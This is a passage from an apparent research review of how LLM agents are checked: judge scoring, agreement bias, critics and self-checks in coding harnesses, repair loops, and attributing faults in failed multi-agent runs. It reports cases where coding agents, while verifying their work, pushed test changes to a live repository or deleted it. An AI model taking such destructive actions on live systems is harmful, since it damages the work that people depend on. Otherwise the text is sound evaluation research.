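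The best next action is often debatable as well. In one example, a function wrongly treated the addresses of Mercurial repositories as Git addresses. A judge that saw only the proposed actions chose a rewrite of the function that still accepted malformed addresses, while a judge that also saw the result of each action chose one that rejected valid addresses. A third judge, which used a checklist, chose to test the two reported addresses again. The researchers count this as correct because it avoided both faulty edits, but the agent had already run that test a few steps earlier and seen it fail, so repeating it would have added no information.

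### Scores that use the judge's uncertainty

Choosing among proposed actions at every step had a larger effect in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026). On TauBench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 48.7% of the time when it proposed one action per step, 54.0% with three and 55.7% with nine. On Terminal-Bench, where agents work in a command line, the corresponding rates for Gemini 3 Flash were 49.8%, 51.4% and 54.3%.

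Their judge needs no extra training. An ordinary judge writes down a score, which hides how sure it was. Kwok and colleagues instead read the probability that the model assigns to each possible score and take the average:

R = Σ p(v) × φ(v)

where p(v) is the probability of score v and φ(v) is its numerical value. Suppose a judge on a five-point scale gives one candidate a 60% chance of a 5 and a 40% chance of a 4, and gives another a 55% chance of a 5 and a 45% chance of a 3. An ordinary judge would most likely write 5 for both. The averages are 4.6 and 4.1, which separates them.

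The full method uses a 20-point scale, repeats the judgment several times and averages over separate criteria. For coding tasks, the criteria are whether the work meets the specification, whether the output has the right form, and whether the logs contain errors.

Ties are a problem for ordinary judges. The researchers compared two attempts at speeding up a database query, one correct and one not, 100 times. A judge that wrote scores from 1 to 5 preferred the correct attempt 12 times and gave a tie 88 times, so breaking ties at random would make it right about 56% of the time. Averaging over the same scale raised this to 69%, and using the 20-point scale raised it to 77%. Like most of the paper's results, these figures come from judging finished runs, so they don't show how well the method distinguishes between single actions.

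### Why the gains differ

Three candidates per step added 5.3 points on TauBench, but changed MiniMax's result on SWE-bench Verified by only +0.7 points in the preliminary study and −0.2 in the main one. The number of candidates therefore can't be the main reason.

Part of the gap comes from the agents' different initial failure rates. The TauBench agent failed about half of its tasks, and the coding agent failed a quarter. Using nine candidates removed 14% of failures on TauBench and 9% on Terminal-Bench. For MiniMax, checking every step with five candidates removed 2% of failures, while the selective method removed 7%, close to the Terminal-Bench figure.

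The tasks also differ in how easily an agent can recover. A coding agent that makes a bad edit can run the tests, see them fail and undo the change, but a customer-service agent that issues a wrong refund has already changed the customer's record. Preventing a bad action therefore matters more in customer service, though neither study tests this explanation.

The scoring method may contribute too, but it doesn't guarantee a large gain. Zou and colleagues used it to choose among three finished runs, with the agent's own model as judge, and gained 0.4 points with MiniMax and 1.7 with DeepSeek. The clearest test would be to run both judges on the same agent's proposed actions. Chance is also a factor, since a gain of 4.5 points on Terminal-Bench is only four of its 89 tasks.

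At the illustrative prices above, generating nine candidates per step would make the agent's own calls cost 3.9 times as much as in a plain run, before any judging and assuming the run didn't get shorter. Kwok and colleagues don't compare this with spending the same amount on complete runs. In a separate test on Terminal-Bench, choosing among 20 finished runs raised success from 52.6% to 67.4%, a much larger gain than choosing at each step, but it also cost much more.

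### Judges that approve too much

A judge can also fail by approving almost everything, which Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025) call agreement bias in *Let's Think in Two Steps*. Their judges, models that can read images, looked at the screenshots and actions from about 1,300 agent runs on websites and desktop computers and judged whether each run had succeeded. The catch rates and false alarm rates in the table are for whole runs.

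| Judge | Catch rate, plain | Catch rate, two steps | False alarms, plain | False alarms, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 34% | 51% | 4% | 10% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 65% | 4% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55% | 76% | 6% | 12% |
| GPT-5, with reasoning | 78% | 87% | 14% | 15% |

Stronger judges were less biased, so models released since then may do better. Using a judge from a different family than the agent didn't remove the bias, so the bias isn't just a judge's preference for its own writing. The judges often wrote explanations that justified the agent's mistakes. For example, when an agent had to buy the cheapest product of some kind, a judge approved a run that just took the first search result.

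Voting barely helps because these errors are in the same direction. On the web tasks, a majority vote of eight judgments raised the catch rate only from 47% to 48%. The repeated scoring in *LLM-as-a-Verifier* has the same limitation.

The remedy, self-grounded verification, splits the judgment into two calls. In the first, the judge sees only the task and the opening screenshot, and describes what a good run would involve, such as sorting the products by price. In the second, it sees the whole run and judges it using that description. The calls are separate because a judge that writes the description while looking at the run tends to fit it to what the agent did. In the district example, a judge that first wrote "use the latest census" would be better able to question the figure of 84,000.

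Agreement bias, like the overconfident scores of process reward models, does more damage when a system decides whether work is good enough to continue than when it ranks candidates. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the agent succeeded 22% of the time. A plain judge caught 63% of failures and approved 97% of successes, so about 57% of the runs it approved had failed. A rule like the one in SWE-Verifier is vulnerable to this bias because the small model has to flag the first proposal as bad before any ranking takes place.

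### Checks at the end or every five steps

Andrade and colleagues also used these judges during runs, which allows a small comparison between step checks and outcome checks. The judge sent the agent written feedback rather than choosing among candidates, and the agent then continued working. On the web tasks, the judge intervened only when the agent reported that it had finished. Success rose from 45% without a judge to 46% with a plain one and 54% with the two-step version. Runs with the two-step version used 2.2 times as many tokens as runs without a judge.

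On OSWorld, the researchers tested checks every five steps and checks only at the end. They added the regular checks because the agent, UI-TARS-1.5, tended to lose track of its task and quickly reach a point from which it was hard to recover. With these checks, success rose from 22% to 24% with the plain judge and 27% with the two-step judge. The two-step judge also helped when it intervened only at the end, though slightly less. On this evidence, the quality of the judge mattered more than the timing. A more capable general model supervised the agent, which was a small specialised model, so some of the improvement may come from knowledge that the agent lacked.

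### Placing checks in a workflow

*Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) studies which steps to check in workflows made up of several model calls, which are closer to the pipelines discussed earlier. Each call is a node in a graph, and its output passes to the nodes that depend on it. A step here is the output of one node.

The researchers introduce errors to find the nodes that most need a check. They run the workflow normally, then damage one node, rerun everything after it and measure how much the accuracy of the final result changes. The damage can be a changed instruction, missing context or a faulty output, in the proportions another study found in real multi-agent runs. The node's vulnerability is the average change across these faults. In the district example, they might replace the searcher's population figure with a wrong one and see whether the writer's answer changes.

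In more than 100 workflows for reasoning, mathematics and coding, faults in the last node did the most harm, followed by faults in the first. Later nodes often corrected errors made in the middle, but no node followed the last one to correct its errors. Nodes that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable, while the number of nodes that used a node's output made little difference. Ro and colleagues therefore check the last node first, then the first node, and then the intermediate nodes with the most inputs, until the budget runs out. If the budget allows only one check, this is equivalent to outcome checking.

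This order would work badly in the district example. The planner and the writer would get the first two checks, but the searcher's error is hard to spot by the time it reaches the writer. Vulnerability also measures only the harm an error would do if it occurred, whereas Anand and Singh's allocation model accounts for how likely the error is and how often a check would catch it. If the searcher is wrong in 10% of runs and its errors spoil the result 40% of the time, it causes failures in 4% of runs. That is more than a writer that is wrong in 2% of runs, even if every one of the writer's errors spoils the result. Sherlock can learn a different order for a new field, given example runs and the correct final answers.

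Sherlock also chooses a verification method for each node, because the best method varies with the task and more expensive methods aren't always more accurate. The options include majority voting, debate, a judge, and criticism followed by revision. A single check could cost up to 53.2 times as much as the original call and take up to 28.9 times as long. A trained selector therefore weighs the expected gain in accuracy against the cost.

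To save time, the system lets later nodes start before the check is finished. If the verifier then changes the output substantially, the system discards the work that depended on it and runs it again. For example, if a check takes 10 seconds and the next agent takes 15, running them one after the other takes 25 seconds. Running both at once takes 15 seconds if the output stands and 25 if it doesn't, which averages 18 seconds if the verifier substantially changes 30% of outputs. This works only when the system can undo the later work, so an agent has to wait for the check before it sends an email or makes a payment.

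Ro and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 18.3% over the same workflows without verification. Starting later nodes early reduced execution time by up to 48.7%, and verification cost 26.0% less than with a method that decides where to place checks by Monte Carlo search, which tries many arrangements. The accuracy gain may not come from checking alone, because voting, debate and revision all give a node extra attempts at its task.

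## Sending work back for repair

Repair can succeed even when no existing candidate is right, because the agent tries again with information about what went wrong. In the district example, a verifier notices that the figure of 84,000 comes from an old census and tells the searcher. The searcher looks up the current population, and the system then decides whether to accept the new figure. The loop has four stages (detecting a fault, describing it, revising the work and accepting the result), and each can fail separately.

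Nearly all the evidence on repair comes from single coding agents with a verifier attached. The verifier usually checks a finished piece of work, such as a program, rather than one message in a pipeline.

### Detecting and describing a fault

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, followed ten agents on Terminal-Bench from their first complete solution to their last. The agents almost always checked their first solution. They noticed about 61% of the faulty ones but repaired only 49% of those they noticed, or roughly 30% of all faulty first solutions. Repair rates ranged from 24% to 76% across agents and correlated strongly with final accuracy (0.98). This doesn't prove that better repair causes better results, since an agent that is good at the tasks will also be good at fixing its attempts.

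How well an agent repairs its work depends heavily on what the verifier tells it. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026), two small models planned short sequences of commands for text adventure games. A program rejected any plan that contained an impossible command, and the model had four attempts in total. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 28% of 50 games when the program reported only which command was invalid, 36% when it also quoted the command, and 72% when the program listed up to 12 commands that were possible at that point. The corresponding rates for Llama 3.1 8B were 16%, 18% and 58%. The same information worked about as well in ordinary prose as in labelled fields. In such small games, though, a list of possible commands nearly gives away the answer, and few verifiers of real work could produce one.

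*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) tested more realistic feedback. Its benchmark gives a coding agent 20 consecutive requests to change the same codebase, so each builds on the agent's earlier code. Hidden tests check the code after every request. When GPT-5.6 got one chance to repair a failed request within the same conversation, it succeeded 30.0% of the time if told only that verification had failed, and 46.4% if told which test had failed. With only the basic failure message, its success rate reached 47.6% after four rounds and 53.9% after eight.

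Here a step is one request, and repair happens before the next request builds on the mistake. Across ten models, the average share of chains whose final code passed every test rose from 51% to 59% when each failed request was followed by one bare message. The gains ranged from 1.1 points for GPT-5.6 to 22.1 for GLM-5.3. Once repaired, a mistake no longer made the next request more likely to fail, which is good evidence for fixing errors early. But hidden tests are a far better verifier than most pipelines have. Cuadron and Gupta also did not compare these repairs with the same amount of repair at the end.

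### Repairs that break correct work

A mistaken diagnosis can do more harm than a missed fault. In *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), models repaired formal specifications, such as logical formulas. When the models used their own diagnosis, they broke 11.8% of the specifications that had been correct, and broke more than they fixed. When they used a diagnosis made by a program, they broke 1.3% of the correct ones.

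The harm also depends on whether the agent still has the conversation in which it wrote the code. When Cuadron and Gupta deliberately rejected some correct submissions, GPT-5.6 broke 1.4% of them in the original conversation and 7.0% in a new one. In a new conversation with the failing tests named, it repaired 28.2% of real faults, compared with 46.4% in the original conversation, although the two sets of faults were not identical.

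With these figures, the earlier break-even condition implies that if the agent is right 95% of the time, checking helps when the catch rate is more than about 0.6 times the false alarm rate, provided the repair happens in the same conversation. If the repair happens in a new conversation, the catch rate must be almost five times the false alarm rate. Both thresholds assume that a false alarm that names a test does no more damage than one that doesn't. A pipeline should therefore return faulty work to the agent that produced it, with its context intact, instead of starting a new one.

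Stopping at the right time limits the damage. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (Wu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns the break-even condition into a stopping rule. If a repair fixes wrong work with probability α and breaks correct work with probability β, the system should stop once the probability that the work is correct reaches α/(α + β), which is also the limit that repeated correction approaches. This threshold was 95% in their most favourable setting and 29% in a deliberately harsh one, so work that is 60% likely to be correct should be repaired again in the first setting but not in the second.

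The harsh setting used a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with badly matched prompts on grade-school mathematics. Five repairs in a row, regardless of the verifier's output, cut accuracy from 70.0% to 11.6%. Stopping when most of eight verifier votes were approvals gave 69.0%. A rule based on estimates of α, β and the verifier's error rates gave 72.2%, which is not clearly better than making no repairs. In the favourable setting, five unconditional repairs raised accuracy from 74.0% to 87.5%.

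When the verifier can barely distinguish correct work from incorrect work, Wu and colleagues recommend keeping the old version unless the new one wins by a wide margin, in their case five of eight votes. With one such verifier, the estimated rule lowered accuracy from 80.3% to 22.3%, while the margin rule left it at 79.3%.

### Seventeen ways to check a coding agent

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison of ways to organise checking and repair. A harness is the software around a model that supplies its instructions and tools and decides when its work is finished. The researchers tested 17 designs with seven coding models on about 30 tasks each from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified, with three trials per task. They chose the tasks partly by how often models solved them, so the scores don't represent the full benchmarks.

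The designs differ in when the check takes place and who makes it:

- An initial instruction tells the agent to run its work and fix what is wrong, instead of just rereading it.
- A reminder gives much the same instruction during the work, either after each edit or every third turn after the first edit, up to four times.
- A completion gate responds when the agent tries to finish. Some versions ask it to inspect or run its work again. Others tell it that an automated check has found the task incomplete, although no such check has taken place.
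- An independent critic examines the finished work before the harness accepts it. If the critic objects, the agent revises the work, and the harness accepts the next version without another review.

The critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, which costs less per token than six of the seven coding models. It started without the agent's conversation but had access to the same live workspace, where it could run the program and write its own tests. It was instructed to approve only what a test had demonstrated and not to change the agent's files. Together, the agent and critic form a small multi-agent system with one worker and one reviewer.

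The table gives the range of average gains over the seven models, in percentage points, and costs relative to an unchecked agent. Without checks, accuracy averaged 55.1% on Terminal-Bench and 70.9% on SWE-bench Verified. The last column, calculated from the published scores, shows how often a model did worse on a benchmark with the check than without it.

| Check | Designs | Terminal-Bench gain | SWE-bench gain | Terminal-Bench cost | SWE-bench cost | Scores that fell |
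|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial instruction | 2 | +1.2 to +3.3 | −1.1 to +3.9 | 1.03–1.08× | 0.93–0.94× | 9 of 28 |
| Reminders during work | 3 | +3.5 to +5.4 | −0.3 to +3.6 | 0.90–1.12× | 0.85–0.89× | 11 of 42 |
| Request for a self-check at completion | 5 | +0.7 to +4.8 | −0.5 to +4.1 | 1.13× for the best | 1.20× for the best | 22 of 70 |
| Automatic rejection at completion | 3 | +2.1 to +6.0 | +4.1 to +6.2 | 1.60–1.76× | 1.48–1.56× | 5 of 42 |
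| Separate critic | 4 | +5.9 to +9.5 | +3.9 to +6.6 | 1.13–1.25× | 1.00–1.04× | 5 of 56 |

The critic's lowest reported gain on Terminal-Bench, 5.9 points, comes from a design that Zhang and colleagues compared with an unchecked score of 56.8% instead of the usual 55.1%. Measured against 55.1%, the gain would be 7.6 points.

The absolute gains are less certain than the differences between designs, because nearly all the designs share the same unchecked runs. MiniMax-M2.5 improved on SWE-bench Verified under all 17 designs, and Qwen3.7-Max and Qwen3.8-Max did so on Terminal-Bench. Some of these agents may have scored low by chance in their unchecked runs. The costs are also approximate. A critic always adds to the cost because it starts only after the agent has finished, so a ratio of 1.00 means that the agents' own work happened to cost slightly less in those runs.

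### Self-checks against an outside critic

Without reminders, the agents rarely tested an edit before making the next one, and a recognised test followed only 6% to 14% of their editing turns. With reminders, they tested more often at little or no extra cost, and they generated 14% to 25% less text on Terminal-Bench. But an agent may still test the wrong thing. In one run, the agent confirmed that a document compiled without warnings but missed that some of its word substitutions broke the task's rules.

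When an agent tried to finish, asking it to reread its changes raised scores by only 0.7 and 0.5 points on the two benchmarks. Telling it that the task was incomplete worked better, even though this message contains no information about the work, since every agent receives it the first time it tries to finish. In the repair formula, the catch rate and the false alarm rate are therefore both 100%. The agents typically worked for another 12 to 19 steps after the message, which explains the high cost.

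Automatic rejection is a useful comparison for the critic because it shows how much an agent gains just by continuing to work. On SWE-bench Verified, the two were about equally accurate, but the critic cost about a third less. On Terminal-Bench, the best critic design gained 9.5 points and the best rejection design gained 6.0, so the critic's findings probably added something beyond the benefit of extra work.

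The advantage varied widely between models. Kimi-K2.7-Code did worse on Terminal-Bench under 10 of the 13 self-checking designs, by as much as 8.3 points. With a critic, it improved in three of four cases on Terminal-Bench and gained 13.8 to 20.7 points on SWE-bench Verified. Without this model, the critic's average gains on SWE-bench Verified would be 1.9 to 4.8 points. Four of the critic's five negative results were on SWE-bench Verified, and the largest loss was 3.4 points, or three runs.

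Zhang and colleagues also built VisualBench, a set of 18 tasks such as games and interactive 3D scenes, for which human raters compared checked and unchecked results without knowing which was which. Net preference is the share of comparisons that the checked version won minus the share it lost. It was +13.2 to +23.8 points for the critic, compared with −3.2 each for initial instructions and reminders, and +2.7 for a self-check near the end. Much of the critic's gain came from one model, Qwen3.8-Max, which scored between +71 and +92 with a critic, while the other six averaged about +4 to +13.

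### A missed date and a damaged repository

One Terminal-Bench task is to write a regular expression (a search pattern) that finds dates in log lines that also contain an internet address. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote a pattern that worked only if the address came before the date. In the unchecked run, the pattern passed all 39 of the model's final tests but failed the official test.

In a run with a critic, the agent again tested its pattern and declared the task finished. The critic then tried a line with the date before the IP address, "logged 2024-05-20 from 192.168.1.1", and the pattern matched nothing. The critic sent the agent this example with an explanation. The agent's first repair failed on the same line, but the agent kept debugging and eventually passed the official test.

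An outside critic helped here but was not essential. In another run of the same task, MiniMax-M2.5 received only a message from the harness that its work was incomplete. The agent ran 26 more tests, which all passed, and then tried a line with the date first. It found the fault and fixed it.

Checking did damage in a task that required a Git server with two branches, each publishing a web page. After Kimi-K2.7-Code finished the setup, it was asked to check it again. It wrote a test that cloned the repository, changed the pages and pushed the changes to the live branches. Publishing worked, but the agent left its test text on the pages and failed the official test. In a run without the extra check, the same model restored the required text after testing and passed.

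The order of events was different when Qwen3.7-Max was told at the start of this task to verify its work. It deleted the repository to prepare for another test, which also removed the script that published the pages. It then rebuilt both but still failed.

Tests like these should run on a copy of the work, or the harness should save the state beforehand and restore it afterwards. The rule against editing files lowers the risk from a critic but doesn't remove it, because running a live system can also change its contents. The agent also needs enough time to make the repair. In another run, a critic correctly confirmed that a program failed to clean up after a cancellation, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before finishing the repair.

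### What the critic reads, and how often it reviews

Each critic received the task and the agent's changes, and in half of the designs it also received the full transcript. The designs also differed in approach. A task-first critic worked from the requirements alone, while a claim-guided critic also tried to disprove what the agent claimed or assumed. The table gives accuracy on the two coding benchmarks.

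| Critic | Terminal-Bench, changes only | Terminal-Bench, with transcript | SWE-bench, changes only | SWE-bench, with transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-first | 62.0% | 64.6% | 77.5% | 74.9% |
| Claim-guided | 62.7% | 63.5% | 76.0% | 77.0% |

The transcript helped slightly in three comparisons and hurt in the fourth. It also raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% and lowered net preference on VisualBench by 2.2 to 8.0 points. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend giving the critic only the task and the changes. A critic that can run the program has less need to read how the agent wrote it. *MAS-ProVe* likewise found that a judge gained little or nothing from the transcript.

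More reviews helped further. The researchers varied the numbers of rounds and critics on Terminal-Bench, using the claim-guided design without the transcript.

| Reviews | Accuracy | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| One critic, one round | 62.7% | $0.47 |
| One critic, up to two rounds | 65.6% | $0.61 |
| One critic, up to four rounds | 66.1% | $0.77 |
| Two critics, one round | 64.4% | $0.60 |
| Four critics, one round | 65.8% | $0.62 |

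Most of the benefit of more rounds came from the second round, the earliest one that checks whether the repair worked. The third and fourth together added only half a point. The effect again differed between models. A second round raised Qwen3.7-Max from 59.5% to 70.2% but lowered Kimi-K2.7-Code from 60.7% to 58.3%.

Four critics did almost as well as four rounds. They cost about a fifth less, since the agent received all their objections at once and revised its work only once. Any one critic's objection was enough to send the work back. If each critic caught 60% of faults and wrongly objected to 10% of correct work, and their errors were independent, the four together would catch 97% of faults and send back 34% of correct work. Critics built on the same model share some of their errors, so both rates probably rise by less than this.

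### Why weak reviewers can still help

Other studies have found much less benefit from reviewing finished work. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-5.5 reviewed its own patches for 470 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. It fixed seven failing patches but broke two working ones, so the number that passed rose only from 380 to 385. The instructions prohibited running tests during the review, so the model lacked the kind of evidence that exposed the fault in the date pattern.

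*Vestrum* (2026) describes trying a separate reviewer while developing a coding harness. The reviewer improved no results on the hidden tests, caused a new failure and cost 2.1 times as much. An alternative that tried to break the finished code with executable tests improved results on two tasks but used 18 to 43 times as many tokens. These were development runs, not a controlled comparison, but they show that a separate reviewer doesn't guarantee better results or a low cost.

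A poor reviewer can still help if correct work usually survives a false alarm. Critics may therefore be useful despite the results of Cuadron and Gupta, in which ten models that reviewed finished implementations judged only 53% of them correctly. Suppose an agent is right 55% of the time, and a reviewer flags 60% of wrong work and 50% of correct work. If the agent fixes 30% of the wrong work it reopens and breaks 2% of the correct work it reopens, accuracy rises to 62.6%, although the agent reopens half of its correct solutions unnecessarily. This calculation would not justify using the reviewer where its judgment is final, such as to choose between two solutions or to block a release.

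### What the comparison shows about timing

The critic produced the largest gains, and it worked at the end. Unlike a pure outcome check, it examines a live workspace, finds out how the work fails and gives the agent a chance to fix it before the harness accepts it. The critic therefore has the evidence and the chance for repair that are usually the advantages of an early check, so its gains are not evidence that outcome checking beats step checking.

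The critic and the self-checks differ in timing, but the critic also starts with a fresh context, follows much more detailed instructions and is usually a different model. To isolate the effect of timing, an experiment would have to use the same critic during the work and at the end.

Three of the self-check designs can be roughly compared because they gave similar instructions to run and inspect the work, all in the system role, which is used for instructions from the harness rather than the user. On Terminal-Bench, the gains were 3.3 points when the instructions were sent at the start, 3.5 after edits and 4.5 at completion. On SWE-bench Verified, they were 3.9, 3.6 and 1.5. Neither benchmark gives a clear reason to prefer checks during the work, although the after-edit design could send four messages and the others only one.

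Timing mattered more when an agent was about to run out of time. In two designs, the harness also intervened once 80% of the time limit had passed, even if the agent was still working. This raised the gain from a self-check by 0.7 points on Terminal-Bench and 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified. It raised the gain from automatic rejection by 3.9 points on Terminal-Bench and 2.1 points on SWE-bench Verified. A check that waits for the agent to finish misses runs that never finish. With Kimi-K2.7-Code, only about half of the Terminal-Bench runs reached the completion gate.

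How well a critic would work in other pipelines depends on what it can still test at the end. It can run a finished program and expose an early mistake by trying the right input, but it can't test the finished sentence about the district's density that way.

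## Finding the faulty agent and step in a failed run

Unlike a verifier in a live pipeline, a model that diagnoses a failed run has the complete transcript and is told that the run failed. If it still can't find the decisive error, a verifier with only part of the transcript seems unlikely to find it reliably.

This inference may be too pessimistic, because a live check only has to detect that a step is wrong, while failure attribution also has to identify which error decided the outcome. In the district example, a verifier can reject the figure of 84,000 because the census is old, without determining whether a later agent would have replaced it. Most studies measure only attribution, but a recent one gave the same models both tasks.

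### Two definitions of the decisive step

The more common definition comes from Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* An error is decisive if correcting it, and letting the later steps adjust, would have turned the failure into a success. If a run contains several such errors, the earliest counts as the cause. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, instead look for the earliest step after which no continuation could succeed.

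Suppose the district pipeline has a fifth agent, a fact-checker that compares the searcher's figures with their sources. The searcher returns 84,000 at step two, the fact-checker wrongly approves it at step three, and the calculator and writer make no mistakes of their own. The searcher caused the failure under Zhang and colleagues' definition, because the run would have succeeded if the searcher had returned the right figure. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the fact-checker caused it, because the run could still have succeeded until the fact-checker approved the figure. If there were no fact-checker and no later agent looked at the source, the searcher would be the cause under both definitions.

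A verifier could prevent this run from failing by rejecting either message, but an attribution benchmark counts only one of them as correct. A verifier with a low attribution score can therefore still be useful.

"No continuation could succeed" is rarely literally true of language models, since there is always a small chance that the writer looks up the population again. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by asking whose job it was to catch the error. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) proposes continuing partial runs to measure their value, much as *MASPRM* does for messages. In the example, the success rate might be 90% after the plan, 60% after the searcher's message and 5% after the approval. The searcher's message would then have lowered the success rate by 30 percentage points, and the approval by another 55.

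### Three ways to read a failed log

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, a benchmark of time-consuming web tasks. In 126 runs, which have at most ten steps each, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system with five agents, and have up to 130 steps. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling which agent and step caused each failure, or nearly half an hour per run. Before they discussed the difficult cases, they were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels.

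The researchers tested three ways for GPT-4o to find the error:

- It reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- It reads the log step by step, decides after each step whether it contains a mistake, and stops at the first one it finds.
- It decides which half of the log contains the mistake, then halves that part again until one step remains.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers when GPT-4o didn't know the correct answer to the original question.

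| Method | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, Magentic-One | Step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 4.2 |
| Whole log | 51.1 | 13.5 | 53.4 | 3.5 |
| Step by step | 26.0 | 15.3 | 32.8 | 8.8 |
| Halving | 30.1 | 16.6 | 36.2 | 6.9 |

Reading the whole log was clearly best for finding the faulty agent, probably because it shows how the agents affected one another. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reading step by step is better for finding the exact step, because models struggle to pick out a detail in a long text. But on the Magentic-One logs, it found the step in only three more runs out of 58 than whole-log reading did, and on the shorter logs, no method beat guessing. The evidence is stronger for tests in which GPT-4o knew the correct answer to the question. In those tests, reading step by step found 25.5% of the faulty steps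 in the shorter logs, compared with 12.5% for reading the whole log.

The better method also depends on how precisely a developer needs to locate the error and how many tokens they can use. On the Magentic-One logs, whole-log reading came within five steps of the error 43.1% of the time, compared with 33.6% for step-by-step reading, and used about a fifth as many tokens. Using the whole log to choose an agent and then reading only that agent's steps raised exact-step accuracy to 12.3%, but used almost nine times as many tokens as whole-log reading alone.

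Step-by-step reading resembles a live check, but such a check could work better than the method's score suggests. In step-by-step reading, the judge stops at the first step it flags. If it wrongly flags 10% of correct steps and the decisive error is at step 20, it has only a 13.5% chance (0.9¹⁹) of reaching the error, so its accuracy on such runs can't exceed that even if it never misses an error it reaches. In a live pipeline, a false alarm might cause an unnecessary retry, but the checking would continue.

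### Higher accuracy since 2025

Later studies improved on these results. Chen and colleagues gave the judge more of the record. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised model. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o trace how errors spread through a run. The table gives their best results, which are not directly comparable because the runs differ.

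| Study | Failed runs tested | Right agent | Right step | What helped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 220 runs with full records | 66.7% | 33.3% | Each agent's inputs, and partial reruns |
| Jiang and colleagues | 790 runs from TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% | Training on 3,208 labelled runs |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.0% | Tracing errors and repeated loops |
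| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, Magentic-One | 74.1% | 32.8% | Tracing errors and repeated loops |

The Who&When logs contain each agent's outputs but not all of its inputs. Chen and colleagues estimate that this makes at least 21% of the failures impossible to attribute reliably. In the district example, such a log might not show whether the calculator failed to use a correct population figure or never received it. Chen and colleagues' benchmark, TraceElephant, also records each agent's inputs and a description of the system. It covers two multi-agent systems and a single coding agent, whose planning and tool-use modules count as separate components. With the full record, a GPT-4o judge that could open individual steps found the faulty step in 30% of runs, compared with 17% when it had only the outputs. These figures, like Chen and colleagues' results in the table, are for judges that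 were given the correct answer or the test result. Without that information, the best step accuracy in their tests was 27.6%. Liao and colleagues' results are for a judge that wasn't given the answer.

With full records, reading everything at once also found the exact step more often than reading step by step (28.1% against 16.7%). This reverses the earlier pattern, so step-by-step reading has no general advantage. Chen and colleagues suggest that the longer records overloaded the model when it read them step by step.

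Partial reruns added three points. The judge proposed up to three suspect steps, and the system reran up to each one with the prompt changed to steer the agent away from the suspected mistake. The judge then checked whether the problem returned in the next three steps.

Early errors were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. The judge found the decisive step 52% of the time when it was in the last third of a run, but only 8% of the time when it was in the first third. A flawed plan can look reasonable until later steps fail. This is a problem for step checks, which are supposed to stop early errors.

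ASCon, a model from Jiang and colleagues with fewer than 10 million parameters, estimates the probability that each agent and step is at fault. It represents each step as a list of numbers and combines it with neighbouring steps and the same agent's other work. On TracerTraj, which covers coding, mathematics and general agent tasks, it found 63.3% of faulty steps, compared with 32.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with a prompt. But its accuracy fell to 20.1% on Who&When without further training. It also relies on later steps, which a verifier checking a run in progress wouldn't have.

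ASCon's estimates were more useful as hints for another model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro found 22.3% of the faulty steps in Who&When by itself and 43.5% when its prompt included ASCon's estimates. This is slightly more than the two models' separate accuracies added together, so in some runs the combination found the faulty step when neither model had picked it alone. ASCon gives every step a probability, which may have helped DeepSeek narrow its search even when ASCon ranked the wrong step first.

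Liao and colleagues' method needs no training. GPT-4o finds the step where the failure becomes visible and traces the information used there back to its sources. It then works forward, marking where errors enter, spread or disappear. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating the same unsuccessful work. These searches produce up to four candidates, and GPT-4o judges which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed. When GPT-4o chose the candidates directly from the record, without these searches, step accuracy fell from 50.0% to 29.4% on the assembled teams and from 32.8% to 19.0% on Magentic-One.

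Newer models can do about as well with a single prompt. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, gave them the logs of the 126 assembled teams, with each step cut to 1,500 characters. GPT-5.5 found the decisive step in 45.2% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 found it in 45.2% to 50.0%. Liao and colleagues' procedure reached only about 40% on these logs with each of three newer open models in place of GPT-4o. The procedure may be too closely fitted to GPT-4o.

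### Disputed labels and late answers

Some of the remaining misses reflect disagreement about the labels. When Chen and colleagues' annotators worked independently, their agreement on which agent and which step was at fault was 0.72 and 0.64, respectively, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Who&When Pro, a larger benchmark described in *ReCast* (2026), avoids this problem by inserting one error into a successful run and keeping the run only if it then fails. The cause of failure is therefore known for all 12,326 runs, although inserted errors may differ from those agents make naturally.

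In *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), GPT-4.1 found the inserted error in 58.8% of 30-step runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 found it in 57.2%. Most of their wrong answers named a later step, with a median of eight steps after the error. The models had apparently mistaken a consequence for the cause. A verifier that checks steps during the run might notice the problem just as late, but it might do better because it would judge the faulty step before more obvious consequences appeared.

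### The same models after and during a run

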